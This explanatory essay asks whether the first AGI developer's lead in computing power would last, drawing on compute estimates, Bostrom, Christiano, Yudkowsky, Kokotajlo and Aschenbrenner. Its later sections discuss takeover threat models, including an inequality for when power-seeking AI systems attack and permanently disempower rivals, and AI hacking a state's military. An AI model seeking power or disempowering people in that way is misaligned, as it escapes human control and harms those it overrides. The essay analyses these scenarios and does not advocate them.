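# Whether the First AGI's Lead in Computing Power Would Last

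## What a compute gap is, and what it means for a lead to last

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build one in much the same way, by training successively better models on very large numbers of specialised chips. That many chips cost billions of dollars, so at any moment some developers have far more computing power than others. Some forecasters think this gap will decide who stays ahead. They expect the first AGI to come from a training run that no rival can match at the time, and its owner to keep the lead because a rival would need a year or more to assemble enough computing power to match it. Others expect several developers to build AGI within months of each other.

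Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise language. "Ahead" can mean having more chips, reaching a milestone earlier, or holding a position that rivals cannot take away, and arguments often shift from one meaning to another.

### Training runs and training compute

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computing job, usually lasting months, that sets these numbers. It normally begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, followed by post-training, in which the model practises more specific skills, such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem.

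Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the run takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, and outsiders then have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the usual formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

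Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%, which gives 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion operations per second × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations (FLOP).

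When a developer has published a model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because that avoids guessing at utilisation. For language models, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. When a developer has published almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate compute from the model's test scores. Such an estimate is useless for studying how compute affects performance, because it is itself derived from performance.

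Epoch AI gives the training compute estimates it calls "confident" a 90% range of a factor of three either way. The range is a factor of ten for "likely" estimates and about 31 for "speculative" ones, which include its estimate for GPT-4. A compute gap is the ratio between two developers' compute, so it inherits the errors in both figures. If those errors are independent, the ratio of two confident estimates is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and the ratio of two likely ones by a factor of about 26. Errors that both estimates share, such as the same wrong guess about utilisation, cancel out, so the ratio is often more accurate than that. Still, if an outsider estimates that one run is three times the size of another, the difference may be due to estimation error.

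### Total compute

A developer's total compute is all the computing power it uses, and the training run for its newest model is a small part of that. The rest goes to experiments, models it never releases, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures total compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Anthropic put a larger share into research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent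 $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

Even within research and development, most compute spending goes to work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they went public. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

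| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, and tests of ideas before committing to them. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the operations is probably lower than their share of the spending.

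The size of a compute gap therefore depends on which compute one counts. OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 35 to 1 on all research and development compute, and by about 15 to 1 on final runs. The periods do not quite match and the shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two ratios is too large to ignore. A follower that can skip experiments because the leader has already done them needs to match only the leader's spending on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to show that followers save in this way.

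The two measures can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while the total compute for developing it, including experiments, probably rose. The article also raises the unsettled question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that generated its training data.

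### Effective compute

Two training runs with the same number of operations can produce very different models, because methods improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute but methods three times as efficient, it is behind by a factor of about 3.3 in effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure the gains, either as the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability or as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years, better algorithms multiplied efficiency more than 10,000-fold while raw compute grew about ten-million-fold. It also finds that some of the most valuable improvements have their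 full effect only at large scale. The efficiency multiplier therefore depends on scale, and better methods may have helped developers with a lot of compute more than they helped small ones.

### A ratio, a head start and a lasting lead

A compute gap is the ratio of the leader's computing power to a rival's. A head start is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. A lead lasts if rivals' ordinary efforts to catch up do not close it. A developer with more compute may not reach a capability first, and one that does reach it first may not gain a permanent advantage.

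Suppose developer A trains with five times the compute of developer B, but B has better post-training, and their systems pass the same tests in the same week. There is a fivefold compute gap but no head start. If they instead have equal compute, but A begins its training run in January and B begins in May, A has a four-month head start and no compute gap. If B then catches up and stays level, A's lead has not lasted. But suppose B, still four months behind with equal compute, puts its system to work in far more businesses. B uses what it learns from them to improve the system, spends the revenue on more chips, and overtakes A and stays ahead. B then has a lasting lead, even though it started four months behind with no compute advantage.

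A compute gap can fail to bring a lead, as happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model up to then. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. That August, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new techniques for training models to reason, which it estimates could cut the pretraining needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. The episode is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, because the techniques were new and OpenAI had not yet learned to apply them at full scale.

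### Why the first AGI may have no date

To measure how long a lead lasts, we need to know when the first developer reached AGI, and that is already in dispute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run to date, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to judge whether Astra meets the definition. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

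AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and the field has no generally accepted test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act on their own and outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh is confident that Astra will fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

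ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, defines AGI more strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the second case, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

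Other people put the date years earlier or years later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could already attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to see original thought. He would test for this by giving a system only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's results of 1905. In October 2026 he estimated that AGI was two to three years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*.

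So the length of the first developer's head start depends on where one draws the line for AGI, and the identity of the first developer may too. No one is now obliged to draw that line. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to the arrival of AGI, but Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term no longer has that role. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology writer Siegler quotes these remarks with some impatience in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

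Secrecy makes the date even harder to determine. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society relays OpenAI's statement that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. A developer may therefore have reached a given level of capability earlier than its release dates suggest. The practical approach is to choose a particular capability, such as doing the work of an AI researcher, and ask when each developer had it.

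### The question and the answers to it

Suppose one developer is the first to build a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, with a training run several times larger than any rival's. Will rivals close that lead through ordinary efforts, such as buying chips, doing their own research and learning from the leader's products, and if so, in how many months?

Some people think the lead would last. In the extreme case, it would grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

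The opposing view is that rivals catch up within months. One piece of evidence for it is that the models anyone can download and run at home are only a short way behind the best models. Epoch AI concluded from this at the end of 2025 that any frontier capability would probably be widely available in less than a year.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) finds that whether a lead lasts depends on whether it reinforces itself. Sytsma models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. The follower catches up when ideas spread quickly and investment is slow to respond. But even a modest lead can widen until the follower can no longer close it if better AI speeds up further AI progress, or if income from using AI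 pays for hardware faster than the follower can invest. Both outcomes occur across wide ranges of assumptions in the simulations. Self-improving AI is enough to make the lead widen in this way, but reinvested income and the experience gained from wide use can also do so without it.

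## The case that the first developer stays ahead

For the size of its training run to keep the first developer ahead, four premises have to hold:

1. The first AGI comes out of a training run far larger than the next largest.
2. A rival needs a year or more to match that run.
3. No rival can reach the same capability with much less compute.
4. The leader uses the interval to pull further ahead.

Those who come closest to defending all four today are usually talking about countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that well-enforced American export controls could keep China from getting that many chips. The United States and its allies would then have such systems to themselves for a time,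 and because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that lead into a durable one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds a reason to believe premise 3 by arguing that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the one with more chips tends to find more improvements, and its own models increasingly help with the search. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens export controls and stops Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in both measures.

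Neither text supports premise 1 for a single company. Amodei expected several American companies to have the millions of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter controls, but that estimate compares the total compute of two countries. Applying the case to companies requires showing that a similar gap could open between, say, OpenAI and Google.

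One argument for premise 4 doesn't require any new chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superintelligence, points out that a training run frees its chips when it ends, so the developer can use them to run many fast-thinking copies of the new system. If those copies can do AI research, the developer with the largest run also has the largest new research staff. Nick Bostrom noted a limit to this kind of expansion in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project that starts on modest hardware can buy a thousand times more, but one that already fills expensive supercomputers cannot cheaply do the same. The larger the first run is, the less room its owner has to scale up afterwards, so premise 1 makes premise 4 somewhat harder to satisfy.

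### What happens if one premise fails

Suppose developer A builds AGI with five times the training compute of developer B's largest run. If premise 1 were false and the two runs used equal compute, A would be ahead only by its head start. If premise 2 were false, B would catch up as soon as it could buy chips or move them from other work. B might have plenty to move. OpenAI, for example, spent less than a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute budget on final training runs.

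If premise 3 were false, B would not need the extra chips. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, B could train a system as capable as A's on its old budget after 14 months, and sooner if it learned from A's product.

Premise 4 matters because the first three give A only a head start. To keep its lead, A has to improve its system during that year or more at least as fast as B improves its own, and B has the easier job because it can see what worked. A lead can also last for reasons other than the size of the first run, such as the reinvested income in Sytsma's model.

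If the four premises were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. But they are not really independent, and the combined chance is higher if, for instance, raw compute matters more than anything else in building AGI, since that makes premises 1 and 3 both more likely.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, which is one large enough that its holder could dominate the world. A lasting lead can fall far short of that. A company could sell the world's best AI for twenty years and still have to obey courts and pay taxes.

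Very powerful AI does not automatically give anyone such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity while working for many different owners, in which case no one could direct them as a single force.

A project that has the advantage may also choose not to use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946, the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused, and the monopoly ended after four years, when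 the Soviet Union got its own bomb in 1949.

Anthropic does not expect a permanent winner either. It sometimes calls the competition with China a race, but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line where one side wins for good.

### The speed of takeoff and the usual lag

Bostrom argues that whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag between the leading project and the next. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of intermediate length, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

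To estimate the lag, he looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. His figures are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
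| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Several warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Three of the six lags are four months or less and three are three years or more, so the average of about 26 months is not close to any of them. The lags also depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but Bostrom gives a lag of 36 months because he counts its first "true" fusion bomb, tested in 1955. It would be similarly difficult to decide whether two developers claiming AGI had achieved the same thing.

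Lags used to be far longer. China, for example, kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further but won't eliminate them, because some projects will always have better staff or happen on better ideas. Espionage and published information often helped the Soviet Union, and a follower in AI would have both. Still, six contests between two superpowers are weak evidence about competing companies, which hire each other's staff and sell their products to the public.

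A leader can win even when the takeoff lasts longer than its lead over the follower. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff and a leader six months ahead. For the first nine months, progress comes mostly from human researchers and other outside help. Then the system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes most of the improvement itself, and it becomes strongly superintelligent three months later. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

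Followers can catch up by copying the leader, but Bostrom doubts that this always works equally well. A follower a few months behind may be able to copy the leader's methods, while one several years behind may not understand them or have the equipment to use them. A leader whose researchers are AI systems might also leak less, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. If so, premise 3 is more likely to hold once the gap is already large.

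Even an enormous gap does not settle the outcome, because the leader still has to act before the follower can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, express this as an inequality. They consider AI systems that seek power for themselves, and call any action an attack if it permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. One system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

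where all three times are in the same unit, such as days or months. If the lag averages 15 units, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and the same defence time, it is close to 100%. A head start therefore means little on its own, and if defences take longer to prepare than attacks, the leader can win with almost no head start.

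The length of the takeoff does not appear in the inequality because it is the same for both systems in the basic model. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but a quick takeoff can still matter by producing a system so capable that it needs very little time to attack. The model also assumes that the leader attacks when it can. The United States did not attack in the 1940s, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show in a later version that a system unsure whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself.

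Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a small project could get this far. In a reply published with Grace's summary, he argues that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Projects have grown since 2014. If AGI costs tens of billions of dollars, as Amodei estimated, a project with that budget would need a jump of a few hundredfold by the same arithmetic. That is still extraordinary, and Christiano considered it unlikely that any project would get its advantage so abruptly.

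### Whether gradual progress can produce a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a project could gain such an advantage without an abrupt jump in AI progress. He described a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of its competitors in technology could probably have dominated them. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be between about 4 months and 3 years. Leads of that length are common in technology today. A project would only have to enter the takeoff with one and keep it for a few years.

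Kokotajlo saw several reasons why the first developer might stay ahead. A project that keeps its innovations to itself is the only one that can use them, and being known as the leader attracts talent and investment. Large companies also lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But a project that sells nothing gives up income, and spies and departing employees take its ideas elsewhere.

In January 2021, he withdrew a central step of the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas only the leader has and the time a rival would need to find them.

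An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose a rival discovers 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that the rival lacks, which is a three-year lead. A decisive 30-year lead would take 300 such ideas. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead is worth 300 ideas, as the original argument requires. But the leader still has only 30, and the rival can now find them in less than four months. To still be three years ahead, the leader has to increase its private stock of ideas tenfold, which is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been at the old speed.

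Whether the leader can do this depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the same way, the leading project keeps its lead in months, and those months become a larger advantage as progress speeds up. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

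Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of four months to three years would be enough during a soft takeoff, and that such leads are common. He no longer believes that a project would normally keep one. In the discussion below the review, he called the result "something close to the opposite conclusion", because a lead shrinks faster when progress is spread more widely among projects. A commenter replied that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, which would make ideas easier to keep secret. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether the effect would be large enough.

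Kokotajlo makes an important exception for a company that does 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thinks that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. A share that large is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 28% of the total compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025. But compute is a crude proxy for research, and others besides those five also do relevant research. Kokotajlo expects the company to gain control of a government from within, through lobbying and activism made far more effective by AI, rather than by defeating one in a war.

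### How many months would equal the Gulf War?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the military version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from better sensors, guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night, rather than from a miracle weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

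The comparison depends on how much faster military technology would advance. The necessary speed-up is 20 to 30 years divided by the length of the lead.

| Calendar lead | Necessary speed-up | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 7 to 10 times | 10 to 15 years |
| 24 months | 10 to 15 times | 7 to 10 years |
| 12 months | 20 to 30 times | 3 to 5 years |
| 6 months | 40 to 60 times | 20 to 30 months |
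| 3 months | 80 to 120 times | 10 to 15 months |

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or somewhat more than ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal roughly 20 to 30 years of normal military progress, similar to the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would match it only if progress were at least twice as fast again. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead over China in AI models at "at least several months". At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of military progress, far less than the coalition had.

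He also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves itself very rapidly. The Gulf War offers little support for this, since the speed-up would have to be at least 40-fold. He argues instead that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, before the systems' owner had built much new equipment.

The leader would also have to turn laboratory progress into weapons its military can use. In 1991, the coalition had already built its equipment and trained soldiers to use it. For a year's lead to have the same effect, manufacturing, testing and training would have to speed up along with invention. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do the manufacturing, but someone would have to build those factories within the same year. Software is an exception. Anthropic expects that a state would need only weeks to field a new ability to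 find security flaws or direct drone swarms. A short lead is therefore more plausibly decisive in cyberwarfare than in a war of tanks and aircraft.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A state that has them can threaten terrible damage even if its army is decades out of date. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would find ways to locate hidden submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any that were left. He may be right, but the Gulf War is not evidence for this, and the lead needed to overcome a nuclear deterrent could be much longer than 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress.

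Aschenbrenner does not expect the United States to keep its lead by default. He thinks American algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. In his view, the leading companies protect these secrets so badly that China could steal them, or steal a finished AGI and skip the training run.

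## The case that rivals catch up within months

Paul Christiano doubts that the first developer to build AGI would pull far ahead of its rivals. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already change the world and be very profitable. Investors would anticipate these profits, so by the time one developer could build AGI, others would have been spending heavily on the same technology, and some would be close behind.

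He applies this to the cost of training. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform the world. That AI would bring in six months of "absurd profits". So when the leader starts its training run, someone has probably already finished one that cost about half as much.

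History gives this picture some support. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, notes that chess engines, ships and computers all improved along fairly smooth curves. Christiano forecasts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. But Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

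If Christiano is right, premise 1 is false, because the second-largest run is not far behind the largest. Premise 4 also looks weaker, since AI that speeds up research would arrive gradually and rivals would have it too. But his argument doesn't affect premises 2 and 3. If one company did train with ten times anyone else's compute, we couldn't use his argument to estimate how soon the others could match it.

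*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, notes that high fixed costs could leave only a few leading projects even if AI progress is smooth. If a system costs tens of billions of dollars, there may be only three or four developers within months of each other.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a debate about the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that AGI will have precursors but disagree about how much a precursor can do. Yudkowsky thinks a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

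Yudkowsky's main physical comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown by about as much, although the two piles are nearly identical. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes able to improve itself. He thinks a system that is mediocre at self-improvement may well come first, but perhaps only a month or an hour earlier.

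Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison supports a lasting lead less than it first appears to. A rival whose system stands at 0.999 is also improving, and ordinary research would take it across the same threshold soon afterwards. The leader has to do all of its growing before then. Yudkowsky therefore needs the chain reaction to be quick as well as sudden, so his argument, like Bostrom's, depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the lag. However, he doesn't need premise 1, because in his picture the developer that crosses first wins even if its rival has just as many chips.

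Yudkowsky also doubts that all the investment will go to the right place. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators need to believe in "secrets", important facts that are discoverable but that few people know. The industry might spend enormous sums on AI while one developer spends $1 billion on compute for the method that leads to AGI, before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. That developer would have a tenfold lead in the only compute that matters, and comparing the companies' chips would not reveal it. Yudkowsky's precedents are the Wright brothers, whose budget was tiny compared with all spending on transport research, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. Other companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no team of similar size and resources was trying to build a system like AlphaGo.

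Christiano thinks AlphaGo shows the opposite. Progress in Go jumped because the field moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and even then the jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress. A developer cannot repeat that in an industry that has already spent trillions, because its competitors have already made the easy gains. He answers the chimpanzee example similarly. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they would already have made such a change.

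He would, however, move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. There would then be less reason to expect smooth progress, because such a steep rise in spending could let one developer skip stages that competitors would normally have filled in.

At least one of Christiano's predictions has held up badly so far. In 2021 he guessed that Nvidia would lose its lead in AI chips, partly because Google was catching up quickly, and would have to give up its high markup. Five years later Nvidia is still the dominant supplier. Yudkowsky had pointed to a similar company, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which stays ahead even though competitors invest billions. Heavy investment by rivals is therefore not enough to close every gap, although chips may be a poor guide to AI models. Making chips takes factories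 and long experience, whereas a developer that has a model can copy it in seconds.

His expectation about the AI developers has held up better. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of the five big American developers had about three times as much total compute as the smallest at the end of 2025. They were also training broadly similar models. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, calling it imaginable but a little less likely that the path to AGI would run through the middle of the gold rush. One of the five could still turn out to have a secret the others lack.

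### What each expects between first and second

Christiano expects the second developer to have a recognisably similar system that already earns a lot of money. In his account, AI at some point doubles the speed of AI research across the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. A leader a few months ahead would be further along in this acceleration, but its rivals' research would be speeding up too. He thinks that when AI first contributes as much as human researchers, it would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

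He has a general reason to doubt that a lone system would get far ahead of the rest. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, years earlier there should have been one that could do the same in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off.

Yudkowsky expects events to be much less orderly. The first AGI might be what he calls a "weird powerful prototype", a research system not yet sold. Regulators could take years to approve the products it makes possible, so others would get no warning from the leader's income. A competitor might match the leader's revenue and test scores without having an AGI.

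In an example of Alexander's, an AI's "effective IQ" triples every year, and in one year it rises from 66 to 200. The growth is steady, but most of the visible consequences arrive in that year. A rival three months behind would be at about 152 when the leader reached 200, and it would cross every threshold three months after the leader. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept these numbers, but they would disagree about how much the leader could do in those three months.

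The debate is hard to settle from the record so far. Alexander complains that Christiano expects everything to grow at a steady rate, while Yudkowsky expects the same "until we suddenly die", so their predictions match until then. Alexander leans towards Christiano on self-improvement. He points to research groups in which interns do much of the work but still need the professor for the hardest problems. If research has such intermediate levels, he argues, AI should pass through them, and anyone who predicts a sudden jump that isn't yet visible needs positive evidence for it. Some readers moved towards Yudkowsky. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7 after the debate.

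### How many steps ahead is far enough?

Even if Yudkowsky is wrong about thresholds, one developer could still reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt, in *Against racing to AGI*, that being slightly ahead would give that developer power over the rest. They number successive levels of AI capability from 1 upward and argue that people who want to race seem to imagine some level N that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. But if progress is fairly continuous, no single step may give that advantage. A developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

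This doesn't contradict the first three premises. One company could build the first AGI with by far the largest training run, be the only company with AGI for a year, and still end that year only a level or two ahead. But a decisive lead would then require a stronger version of premise 4, because the leader would have to turn its head start into many levels, whereas on Yudkowsky's view a single step might be enough.

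The numbers 15 and 30 are only illustrations, and nobody knows how large the necessary gap is. Its length in months depends on the pace of progress. Fifteen levels take fifteen months at one level a month, but only about three and a half months at one level a week. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* relies on the same relationship.

Diminishing returns could keep a large gap from opening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Brundage and Werner according to which each further gain in ability takes more compute and data than the last. If, for illustration, every level of ability took twice the training compute of the one before, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would be only about 3.3 levels ahead, and a lead of fifteen levels would take nearly 33,000 times the compute. The follower also has the easier task, because it can learn from models the leader has already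 released.

Turning better AI into weapons also takes time, which could give rivals longer to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe's study of earlier technologies for a view that strength in war depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that progress in the robotics needed to build them quickly has been comparatively slow.

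Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make one large concession. If AI systems find much better training algorithms, and those produce systems that find even better ones, a leader might escape the diminishing returns and build a substantial lead. They consider whether this would happen an open question. They also expect that a state about to fall under a rival's control would consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. Either could end a lead, though not through ordinary efforts to catch up.

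### A tenfold advantage and a shrinking gap

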